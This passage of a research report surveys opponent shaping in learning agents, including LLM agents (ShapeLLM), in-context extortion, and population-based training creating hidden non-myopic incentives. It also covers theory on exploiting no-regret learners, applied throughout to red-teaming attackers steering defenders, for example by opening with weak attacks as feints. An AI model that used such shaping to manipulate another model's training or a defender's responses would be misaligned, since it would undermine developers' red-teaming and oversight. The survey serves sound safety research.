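Early in training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply from a high starting level. It then held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, before slowly reducing it towards zero. Segura and colleagues do not explain why the opponent kept cooperating even then. Lack of exploration is a likely reason, because a learner that cooperates in nearly every round rarely finds out what defecting would earn. Something similar happened when the researchers reversed the order of the two moves in the prompt. Both players began by cooperating about 99 percent of the time, and in some runs their policies did not change until the researchers added a training bonus for trying both moves. If exploration is the explanation, the shaper only had to keep cooperation worthwhile for its opponent until the opponent stopped experimenting.

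The matching pennies result also depends on the kind of learner the shaper faced. A player who picks heads or tails at random loses nothing on average, so an opponent that lost almost every round must have become predictable. Segura and colleagues report that their naive learners tended to settle on fixed choices in this game until the team lowered the learning rate. Unlike some learning rules, PPO, the algorithm that trained both players, does not guarantee an average loss close to zero in a long zero-sum game.

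In Chicken, naive learners averaged 2.00, but in each run one player learned to swerve and got 1 while the other learned to drive straight and got 3. Either player could end up in either role. When one player was a shaper, its opponent almost always learned to swerve.

In the last two games, the same method helped the target. In Stag Hunt, 90 percent of the naive pairs settled on the safe but worse outcome, whereas every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag together. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. Naive pairs with the same payoffs still ended in mutual defection, but every shaper led its opponent to cooperate. The researchers also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then gives the shaper a higher reward whatever its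 opponent does, and the shaper ended up cooperating with an opponent that defected.

These results held whether the opponent started out cooperative, undecided or uncooperative. A language model's first moves depend heavily on the letters that label them, so Segura and colleagues searched 325 pairs of capital letters for ones that produced each starting point. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma against all three opponents, though it had to keep cooperating for longer with the uncooperative one. When the researchers presented the payoffs as a table in the prompt, the shaper's reward fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53.

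### Memory and the trial-long objective

The shaper has a longer-term objective and more information than a naive learner, so either could explain its advantage. In an appendix, Segura and colleagues tested the effect of the extra information by training two naive learners and giving one of them counts of the moves so far. This player still updated after every episode to increase its reward for that episode.

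In the prisoner's dilemma, both players ended up defecting and got 1.00 each. In matching pennies, the player with the counts averaged −0.05. In Chicken, it got 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, apparently not through shaping but because the two models happened to start out with the player with the counts often driving straight while the other swerved. When Segura and colleagues changed the opponent's letters to make the opposite pattern more common at the start, the player with the counts got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. ShapeLLM got 2.99 against an opponent with the changed letters.

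The better-informed learner lacked the shaper's trial-long reward. Its counts also reset after each episode, while the shaper's continued through the trial, so it had no record of how its opponent had changed between episodes. It used the naive learner's training settings, while the researchers had tuned the shaper's settings for each game. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and a much tighter limit discouraged large changes to its policy in a single update. The ablation shows that counts from the current episode are not enough for shaping, but it doesn't separate the effects of the longer objective, the longer memory and the slower updates.

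A later test removed the shaper's memory instead. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi published a version of the paper, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2026), at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to an unsigned online summary of that version, shaping failed in the prisoner's dilemma when the shaper lost its record of earlier episodes. This suggests that a long objective is not enough either, at least with 20-round episodes and a prompt that otherwise shows only recent play.

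The most useful missing experiment would be to give a learner counts that continue through the trial but reward it for one episode at a time. Its gradient would have no shaping term, so it should get better at exploiting the opponent's current policy without learning to change that policy for later gain. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence that the span of the reward matters in language models comes from comparing whole training methods, which is less controlled than comparing LOLA with naive learning.

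### How far the ShapeLLM result extends

Segura and colleagues' 2025 experiments used one small model, single-token moves and games with two players and two choices. The online summary of the ICLR version reports that shaping also worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a second small model. These results don't show how shaping changes with model size. A larger model might be better at shaping, harder to shape, or both.

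Each move in ShapeLLM was a single token, so the shaper could influence its opponent only through the mix of two moves. A red-teaming attacker has a vast range of possible prompts, and the defender's update depends on their content. The shaper was also its opponent's only source of training data, and the opponent learned from just 100 moves at a time. A defender in a larger system would usually train on far more data from many sources, so one attacker would have less influence on each update.

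Other researchers have moved to games with language, but with different aims. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* extends Advantage Alignment to language models that exchange messages and have private information. It aims for agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes without being exploitable, and contrasts this with ShapeLLM's steering of opponents into exploitable positions. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a model's influence on its counterpart to the training objective and trains models by self-play in two word games, one cooperative and one competitive. It reports better strategic reasoning across models of several sizes, but this does not show that one model steered another's weight updates. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the ShapeLLM experiments.

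### Agents that adapt within an episode

In ShapeLLM, the opponent's prompt contained only the previous round, so it had almost nothing to learn from within an episode, and any lasting change in its behaviour had to come from changes to its weights. Language models can also adapt to their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when another agent can influence this faster kind of learning in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

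Their agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, and they played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each agent trained on ordinary single-episode reward. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a player with a fixed rule, which took the same five-probability form that Foerster and colleagues used but with randomly chosen values. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of player it was facing.

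Weis and colleagues used two training methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient algorithm that treats other players as part of the environment. The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the sequence of moves, observations and rewards in a game. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move, then chooses a move a with probability

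π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(βQ(x, a)),

where x is the history of the game, p is the network's prediction of the agent's own move, Q is the average simulated reward, and β sets how strongly that reward counts. The agent then retrains the network on the games it has just played. Neither method differentiates through another agent's learning or adds up reward across episodes.

With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then ran two separate ablations. In the first, they gave each agent, at the start of a game, either the probabilities of the fixed-rule player it faced or a marker showing that it faced another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed-rule players, so the agents trained only against each other. For PPI, they also replaced the initial training data with random moves in the second ablation. Both ablations ended in mutual defection.

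The first ablation is the more surprising, because the agents had more information and did worse. An agent that knows its opponent's rule can choose the best reply from the first round, so it doesn't need to learn from the opponent's moves. It can also learn a separate policy for opponents marked as fellow learners, and training pushes that policy towards defection, as it does for any naive pair. Without that knowledge, an agent has to adapt to whatever the other player seems to be doing, which lets the other player reward it for cooperating.

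### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps and test each separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed-rule players. It learned to identify its opponent's rule within a single game and switch to the best response. The agent behaved much like a naive learner, but it adapted over rounds without changing its weights.

They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and earned about 0.9 per round with PPI. In a repeat of the experiment with A2C, it earned about 1.25, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Both scores are below 1.5, the most an extorter can earn while leaving its target no worse off than under mutual defection.

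The evidence for extortion is clearer with PPI than with A2C. Weis and colleagues describe the A2C agent's play as irregular and suspect that it had found a more complex adversarial strategy against the particular network it faced. They also could not tell whether it scored higher because it was better at exploiting its target or because its target was easier to exploit.

Finally, they trained two extorting PPI agents against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative within the game. Weight updates then reinforced this cooperation, and over many games both agents learned to cooperate. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

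In the mixed pool, these steps happen together. The fixed-rule players keep the agents adaptive, adaptation makes them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. Games recorded partway through training fit this account. The agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the same game. They mostly defected against fixed-rule players that did not reward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues had found a similar route to cooperation, but their agents shaped naive learners through weight updates between episodes.

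### Why one episode can be long enough

The experiment with the frozen agent separates shaping within an episode from shaping the target's weights. The target's weights could not change, so the shaping term for θ was zero. The new agent still learned to influence how the target adapted, because all the reward from doing so arrived before the game ended.

Let mₜ stand for what the target remembers at round t. The target's move depends on its weights θ and on mₜ, and mₜ depends on what the adversary did earlier in the game. The adversary's reward for the episode is then

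R(φ, θ) = Σₜ rₜ(φ, θ, mₜ(φ)).

Ordinary training holds θ fixed but lets the target's memory mₜ change. An action that lowers the adversary's reward in round 10 can still become more likely if it changes that memory in a way that raises the adversary's reward in round 20. The shaping term that Sane and colleagues derived for an opponent's beliefs works the same way.

In the two-attack example, the attacks could instead be successive messages in one conversation, with the defender shifting its effort after the first message without updating any weights. The reward for a single episode would then cover both attacks, so it would favour opening with the weaker one as a feint, even if the developer did not add up reward across defender updates.

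The span condition therefore depends on both how fast the target learns and where the developer sets the episode boundary. An objective that ends with the episode gives no reward for shaping a target that learns only through weight updates, but it can substantially reward shaping one that adapts during the episode. PPI's simulated look-ahead covered only 15 rounds of a 100-round game, but its agents still learned extortion, presumably because the frozen target responded quickly.

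In Weis and colleagues' case, the target changes its behaviour to earn more against the player it thinks it has met, and the adversary exploits that process of improvement. This is narrower than considering how the other side will react, which any agent in a multi-step game has to do. If that were enough to count as shaping, a chess player who sets a trap would be shaping an opponent. One could still object that the term is stretched too far here, because a frozen network with a memory is a fixed policy. The line is also blurred for a language model, whose reply to a long conversation may combine some adaptation with a good deal of simple reaction.

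In practice, the two kinds of shaping differ in how long the effect lasts. Whatever an adversary teaches the target in a conversation disappears when a developer clears the target's memory, and it doesn't affect other conversations with the same model. A change to the weights carries over to every later episode and reaches every user of the updated model. Clearing memory between episodes doesn't remove the incentive to shape the target within each one, because the adversary has already received its reward by then.

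Shaping within an episode can also affect the weights indirectly. In the runs with two extorting agents, cooperation began as adaptation within a game and later became part of both agents' trained policies. A red-teaming defender could change in a similar way if it trains on conversations in which an attacker has misled it. The attacker might then benefit in later rounds, even though its training gave it no credit for doing so. If a developer found the defender's weights drifting in the attacker's favour, that alone would not show that the attacker's objective extended past the end of an episode.

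It is less clear how well language models cope with an opponent that reasons about how another agent learns. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models as seeker and hider in a game against several kinds of opponent, including this one. Against it, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. The comparison is rough because prompts and running conditions differed between models. Asking models for more reasoning effort did not consistently improve their results either, so a bigger model or longer reasoning may not protect a target from this kind of opponent.

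## Population-based training: short-sighted learners that act for later rounds

LOLA, M-FOS and ShapeLLM are designed to give agents an incentive to influence an opponent's next update. Red-teaming developers often score each attack on its own, which should remove that incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a short-sighted objective is enough to stop learners from acting for later rounds, using learners far simpler than any red-teaming model. They put each learner in an environment where accepting a slightly lower reward now would bring a higher one at the next step, and gave it an objective that covered only the current step. Ordinary learners didn't accept the lower reward, but many did once the researchers added an outer loop that copied the better learners over the worse ones, even though the reward function stayed the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already raised the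 problem in a workshop paper with Shane Legg, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

### Copying the best learners

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After each interval, which is a set number of ordinary training steps, the software scores every learner and replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth. It then makes small random changes to every learner's training settings, such as the learning rate, and training continues for another interval.

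Population-based training copies the learners' weights as well as their settings, so in a single run it can select many times for weights that produce a particular behaviour. Most outer loops have less control, because they choose only the settings and can affect the weights only through the training that follows.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives its reward for the current step.

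| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one. But cooperating raises its reward on the next step by one point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

If the agent cooperated with probability q last time and cooperates with probability p now, its expected reward is q − p/2 − 0.5. Raising p therefore lowers the current expected reward by 0.5 per unit and raises the next step's by 1 per unit. These two effects correspond to the direct term and the shaping term in an adversary's gradient, except that the agent is changing its own next situation rather than another learner.

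The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The agent can't see its previous move. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount of zero, so later rewards don't count. The outer loop is also short-sighted in a sense, because it scores each learner only on its reward in the last step of the interval.

The agents learned to defect without the outer loop. With population-based training, they often cooperated more than they defected, which Krueger and colleagues count as failing the test. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that agents failed only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. A large population is more likely to contain a few cooperators with unusually high scores, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them before ordinary training pulls them back towards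 defection.

In the supervised-learning test, the learner takes no actions and only makes predictions. It predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. However, if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero on the next step, and so perfectly predictable. Guessing just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but this lowers the total error in the long run if the first number would otherwise have a variance above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent kept the guess near zero, but population-based training with large populations often pushed it above 0.5.

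### Why an interval of one step is enough

Shorter intervals produced more cooperation. Agents cooperated even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's score covers exactly the same step as the inner loop's objective. The outer loop's longer horizon therefore can't be the whole explanation, since shorter intervals should then have produced less cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. A learner that survives selection usually has nearly the same policy as on the previous step, so one that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated on that step and is receiving the benefit. This puts q close to p in the formula above, so the expected reward is about p/2 − 0.5, which rises with p. REINFORCE credits an action only for what it adds to the current reward, so it lowers p, but population-based training favours a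 higher p because it compares learners whose past behaviour has already affected their scores.

The paper's example of this starts with five agents that always cooperate and get 0. One switches to defection and gets 0.5, so the software copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy gets 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector gets −0.5 because it has now defected twice in a row. If one continues the example using the reward table, both defectors soon get −0.5 while the three cooperators still get 0, so the software replaces the defectors one after the other.

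The same selection would not create cooperation among five defectors. A lone cooperator would get −1 on its first step, the lowest score in the group, so the software would overwrite it before it could benefit. In the actual experiments, the learners began with random policies, so some were already fairly cooperative.

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effect of the longer view from that of the correlation. To test the longer view, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE but maximised the total reward over the interval. With this outer loop, agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer reward window can produce the behaviour without any copying of winners.

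### Q-learning with a discount of zero

For the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. The agent kept an estimate of how much each action was worth and took the action with the higher estimate, except for the 10 percent of the time when it acted at random. With a discount of zero, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received when taking that action.

If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, regardless of its current choice, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But a Q-learner tends to repeat its previous action. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which pays −0.5. Its averages therefore mix the effect of the current action with the effect of the previous one.

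In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 failed. In the failed runs, the estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07. An occasional defection after cooperating earns 0.5 and makes defection look better, but if the agent then keeps defecting, it gets −0.5 each time until cooperation looks better again. Krueger and colleagues ran the experiments for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 and still saw the agents cooperating, though they did not prove that this would last forever.

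To produce these failures, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without an initialisation of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that Q-learners often act for later rounds by accident. But it does show that a discount of zero doesn't rule this out, because an algorithm can ignore future rewards and still credit an action with the benefits of earlier ones.

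The agents in all these experiments mostly failed to meet the observability condition. They could not see the state they were changing and had no memory of their earlier moves, apart from the Q-learner's running averages. A fixed habit of cooperating was enough because the environment responded the same way every time, unlike Shaper's opponents.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between one selection and the next, no learner returns to the same copy in that time.

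A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training ranks the learners against each other, so cooperating helps a rival at the learner's own expense. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, and it may reflect noise from selecting so often among so few learners.

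Context swapping also worked for Q-learning, where every agent passed. Q-learning doesn't rank the agents, so context swapping must work there for a different reason. When agents rotate between environments, the previous move in each environment was made by a different agent, so an agent's usual behavior no longer predicts the situation it is about to face.

### A recommender that changes its audience

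The researchers then built a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts one type at the top. The user's loyalty to the service rises or falls depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing a type of article at the top always increases their interest in it. A recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict or by making users' interests more predictable.

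Krueger and colleagues compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and individual users' interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

Every recommender in this simulation changes its audience, because the researchers built that effect in, and more accurate recommenders might cause more change as a by-product. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Recommenders with the outer loop caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners responded to the incentive. This comparison is less clean than the two simple tests, since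 two recommenders with the same accuracy may have reached it at different stages of training. The results also depended on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests.

Context swapping did not help in the recommendation simulation. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. In the simple tests, the copies of the environment differ only in what happened on the last step, so a learner can move between them without a new policy. In the simulation, each copy's audience drifts in its own direction, so a good prediction in one copy may be poor in another. Krueger and colleagues did not think the method suited this environment and reported the experiment for completeness.

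### Which algorithms select for later episodes

An Alignment Forum discussion under Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) looked for a general way to tell which algorithms have this effect. A commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that randomises all of a model's weights whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. Although each decision depends on only one episode, the algorithm should, if run for long enough, end up with a model that succeeds in every later episode. A model that uses one episode to make the next one easier is more likely to last.

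Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient from a single episode leads away from any weights that do worse in that episode but better in later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still held for evolutionary algorithms. He suggested treating it as a warning sign if a parameter's value is more likely to survive training when it causes behaviour that helps in future episodes. By that standard, population-based training is suspect even with an interval of one step, as Krueger and colleagues' results confirm.

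Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in the same discussion that most algorithms in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. He knew of no mechanical test for this property, but advised asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. This is clearly true of Ofer's algorithm, while ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism that would make it true.

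Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, distinguished two ways a model could come to act for later episodes. Population-based training explicitly rewards performance across episodes, so the problem is in the objective the developers chose. A model trained by ordinary methods could also develop aims that extend past the episode because such aims are simpler or easier for training to find. Wei Dai doubted that gradient descent would stop at such a model, since it could keep reducing how far ahead the model looks. Hubinger answered that standard training has no discount between episodes to reduce, so a model might apply its usual discount beyond the episode boundary. Krueger and colleagues' experiments are evidence only about the first way, because an agent with one parameter is too simple to have a separate aim.

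### Habits or plans

*Non-myopia stories*, a later forum post, gives the example of 100 AI systems that collect stamps. Each earns reward for the stamps it collects that day, and every 50 days the developers replace the worst 50 systems with copies of the best 50. According to the post, this copying selects for systems that maximise stamps over all the days. The post leaves open whether engineers who tune a training setup by hand apply enough selection to have the same effect, and says someone should study this empirically.

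One commenter objected that this training would produce a system that repeats whatever behaviour led to stamps in the past, not a stamp maximiser. Some of those behaviours might lead to stamps only later, but the system need not be predicting the results of its actions and choosing the best. The commenter thought a system that did plan this way would win the selection only if its internal model of the world were very accurate, nothing around it could exploit the model's mistakes, and no simpler behaviour worked better for the same amount of computation. The commenter didn't expect all three conditions to hold outside toy problems.

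Another commenter replied that planners have an advantage because they can prepare for situations they have never met, while a system of habits must lose reward before it adjusts. An outer loop can also train a system that already plans, such as the Go program AlphaZero, and leave it a planner. The commenter dismissed the three conditions as either easier to meet than they sound or equally damaging to habits.

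The objection changes little about the question of incentives, because Krueger and colleagues' agents could not plan and selection still led them to give up reward for the sake of later steps. It matters more for what would happen when conditions change. A red-teaming attacker that habitually opens with weak attacks might do well against one defender and badly against another that learns more slowly, but a planner could notice the difference and stop. The second condition would also clearly fail in adversarial training, because the defender trains on the attacker's mistakes, although a defender can also learn to resist a habit.

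*Non-myopia stories* also describes how a planner could reach the correlation effect by reasoning. Suppose each day's stamp collector wants stamps only for that day. Today's collector might think that yesterday's was much like itself and probably made the same choice. It might then take its own decision to help tomorrow's collector as a sign that yesterday's had helped it. The post calls this a form of acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other's choices but expect to choose alike. It notes that gradient descent would normally select against such reasoning during training because it lowers immediate reward.

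### From a passive environment to a learning target

Nothing in Krueger and colleagues' environments was learning to beat the agent, but a target's weights, like the state of those environments, persist between episodes and depend on what the adversary did earlier. So here too, scoring each episode separately doesn't reliably hide the incentive to shape the target if another process selects among adversaries and each adversary's score reflects its own earlier influence.

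That last requirement depends on how the developers pair the models. Suppose each attacker trains with its own defender, and the developers keep the attackers with the highest success rates. An attacker may rank highly because it is good at attacking or because its defender has learned badly, and the developers can't tell which from the ranking. The result with one-step intervals suggests that this is true even if the score comes only from the final round. If all the attackers share one defender, an attacker that weakens it may help its rivals as much as itself, in which case it gains little or no advantage in the ranking, much as in context swapping. The attacker could still benefit if it had left a weakness that only it could exploit.

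Context swapping applies here only by analogy. The nearest equivalent would be to rotate attackers among several separately trained defenders. Those defenders would probably become different from one another, as the audiences did in the recommendation simulation, and an attacker would then face unfamiliar weaknesses. That could spoil the training without removing the incentive. Rotation would also do little if the attackers all shared the same weights, because each would be passing the benefit on to a copy of itself.

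The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to an attacker training against a defender. In the prisoner's dilemma test, one action fully determines the next state, and a sacrifice of 0.5 reliably returns 1. A defender usually learns from many attacks at once, and its training pushes it to reduce the attacker's success, so a single feint would bring a smaller and less certain return. The strongest failures also needed large populations and frequent copying, which would take a lot of compute with large language models.

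As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of these tests in which the environment is a learning model. A small version would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train groups of attacker-defender pairs on single-episode reward, copy the best attackers in half of the groups, and test every attacker against defenders it had not trained with. If copying had selected for shaping, those attackers should have a larger advantage against their own defenders than attackers from the other groups have against theirs.

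## Exploiting learning algorithms: who updates faster and who gains

A defender's training pushes it to lose less often, which should limit how far an adversary can mislead it. Game theorists have worked out this limit for several kinds of learning algorithm. In their usual model, two players repeat the same game for T rounds. The learner picks its moves with an algorithm that responds to past play, while the optimizer plans its moves to maximize its total payoff over all T rounds. The optimizer is like an adversary with a cross-episode objective, and each round is like a short episode followed by an update to the defender.

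### Regret and the Stackelberg value

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the optimizer's actual moves. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the optimizer does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is the learning rate.

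Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Formally, if an action trails by more than γT in a game of T rounds, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

No-swap-regret is a stricter standard than no-regret. A learner meets it if, for each action it played, no other action would have done noticeably better over the rounds in which it played that action.

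The usual benchmark for the optimizer is the Stackelberg value, which is the most it can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the learner makes its best reply. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, the optimizer can keep earning more than this by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that the optimizer can secure almost the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that each learner action is better than any mix of the others against at least one optimizer action. The optimizer adjusts its fixed strategy slightly so that one reply is strictly best for the learner. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with little regret can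 choose those replies in only a tiny share of rounds.

They also proved that the optimizer can't earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where such a learner plays a given action, that action is close to the best reply to the optimizer's average play in those rounds. The optimizer could have produced the same outcome by committing to that average, so it earns at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because no-regret then implies no-swap-regret.

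### A game in which steering pays

An optimizer can gain by steering a mean-based learner that has three actions. This game is adapted from Deng and colleagues' example, but uses a fixed payoff of 0.1 instead of one that shrinks as the game gets longer. The optimizer's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

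The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 points. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, which mean-based learners roughly do in a long game. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. By then, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Against Bottom, Mid would earn the learner a point per round, but its total starts at −500 and only catches up with Right's as the game ends. The optimizer collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds,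 for a total of 900.

A short-sighted optimizer would never spend 500 rounds on Top, because Bottom gives it at least as many points each round, whatever the learner does. Those rounds help the optimizer only through their effect on the learner's later choices. An optimizer that plays Bottom from the start teaches the learner to play Mid and loses about 2,000 points.

The learner earns 0 in total, the same as at the Stackelberg outcome. It has no regret, because playing Mid in every round or Right in every round would not have earned it more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about Deng and colleagues' original game and argues that such learners are predictable, not necessarily exploitable. But the learner has a large swap regret, because it would have earned 450 more points by playing Mid in the rounds when it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have switched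 to Mid.

Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's general problem as steering a point through space. The point is the learner's state, given by its running totals, which almost completely determine its next move. Each action by the optimizer pushes the point in a known direction. M-FOS similarly treats an opponent's training run as one long game.

### The limit in zero-sum games

Zero-sum games leave much less room for steering. Let V be the value of the game, which is the most the optimizer can guarantee itself per round. Take the optimizer's average play over all T rounds. The learner must have at least one action that holds this average to V or less, since otherwise the optimizer could guarantee more than V. If the learner had played that action throughout, the optimizer would have earned at most VT. The learner's actual losses can exceed this by no more than its regret, so

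optimizer's total ≤ VT + learner's regret.

Dividing by T shows that the optimizer's average can stay above V only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

The two-attack defender from the start of the report shows how an attacker can exploit a defender that lacks a no-regret guarantee. If the defender puts 62.5 percent of its effort into attack A, each attack succeeds 37.5 percent of the time, so the game's value to the attacker is 0.375. But the defender always shifts 0.4 of its effort towards the latest attack. An attacker that alternates B and A earns 0.30 and then 0.90, an average of 0.60 for as long as the game lasts. Against the same attacks, a defender that always guarded against A would have held the attacker to an average of 0.30. ShapeLLM's opponent, which lost nearly every round of matching pennies, was also trained by a method without this guarantee.

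*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows how much the optimizer can gain before the average settles when the learner uses multiplicative weights. In continuous time, where the learner adjusts at every instant, the optimizer does best by playing the same mix throughout. Its total gain above VT is then at most log(m)/η, where m is the number of learner actions. In separate rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1, the optimizer can gain up to ηT/2 more.

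Matching pennies illustrates the extra gain. The learner begins by playing heads and tails equally often. The optimizer plays one side, which makes the learner lean slightly towards the reply that would have won. The optimizer then plays the other side, which exploits that lean and returns the learner to equal odds. Each pair of rounds earns the optimizer tanh(η), or roughly η. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the total is about 50 points. The upper limit for any two-action game with these settings is about 119 points, or 0.012 per round.

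Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, call these two gains passive and active surplus. Passive surplus comes from the learner being slow to give up bad actions, and it scales with 1/η. Active surplus comes from the learner's delay in responding to changes in play, and it scales with ηT. An optimizer can collect the passive surplus with a fixed strategy, so a slow learner can lose a lot even to an optimizer that never steers it.

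They also show that looking ahead adds little in zero-sum games. An optimizer that sees the learner's current probabilities and makes the best immediate reply earns at least V per round. The best long-range plan earns at most V plus the learner's average regret. Against a no-regret target, then, a far-sighted adversary's per-round advantage over a short-sighted one shrinks to zero. Planning still helps against the two-attack defender, which does have regret. A short-sighted attacker that could see its position would alternate A and B and average 0.52, which is 0.08 less than the far-sighted one.

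This result is reassuring for red-teaming only to the extent that the game is zero-sum and the defender has a no-regret guarantee. Red-teaming is not exactly zero-sum, because the defender also has to stay useful, so an attacker might gain by pushing it into a trade-off that a zero-sum game can't represent. Ordinary training of a large neural network also doesn't come with a proof that its regret will stay low.

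### How hard the best plan is to find

An optimizer may be unable to find a profitable plan even when one exists. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm falls short of the best possible total against multiplicative weights by a fixed amount per round in some games. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game where a nearly optimal plan would give a nearly optimal tour. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that it still holds when the optimizer can randomise its moves.

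These worst-case results concern nearly optimal plans and don't rule out simpler plans that gain a good deal, such as playing Top for half the game and then Bottom. Efficient algorithms also exist for particular kinds of game, including some auctions and contracts. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, a complicated game may give the adversary an incentive to steer that it pursues only to a small extent.

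### What the optimizer has to know

So far the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that an optimizer cannot secure even the Stackelberg value in every game if it knows only its own payoffs and that the learner uses some no-regret algorithm.

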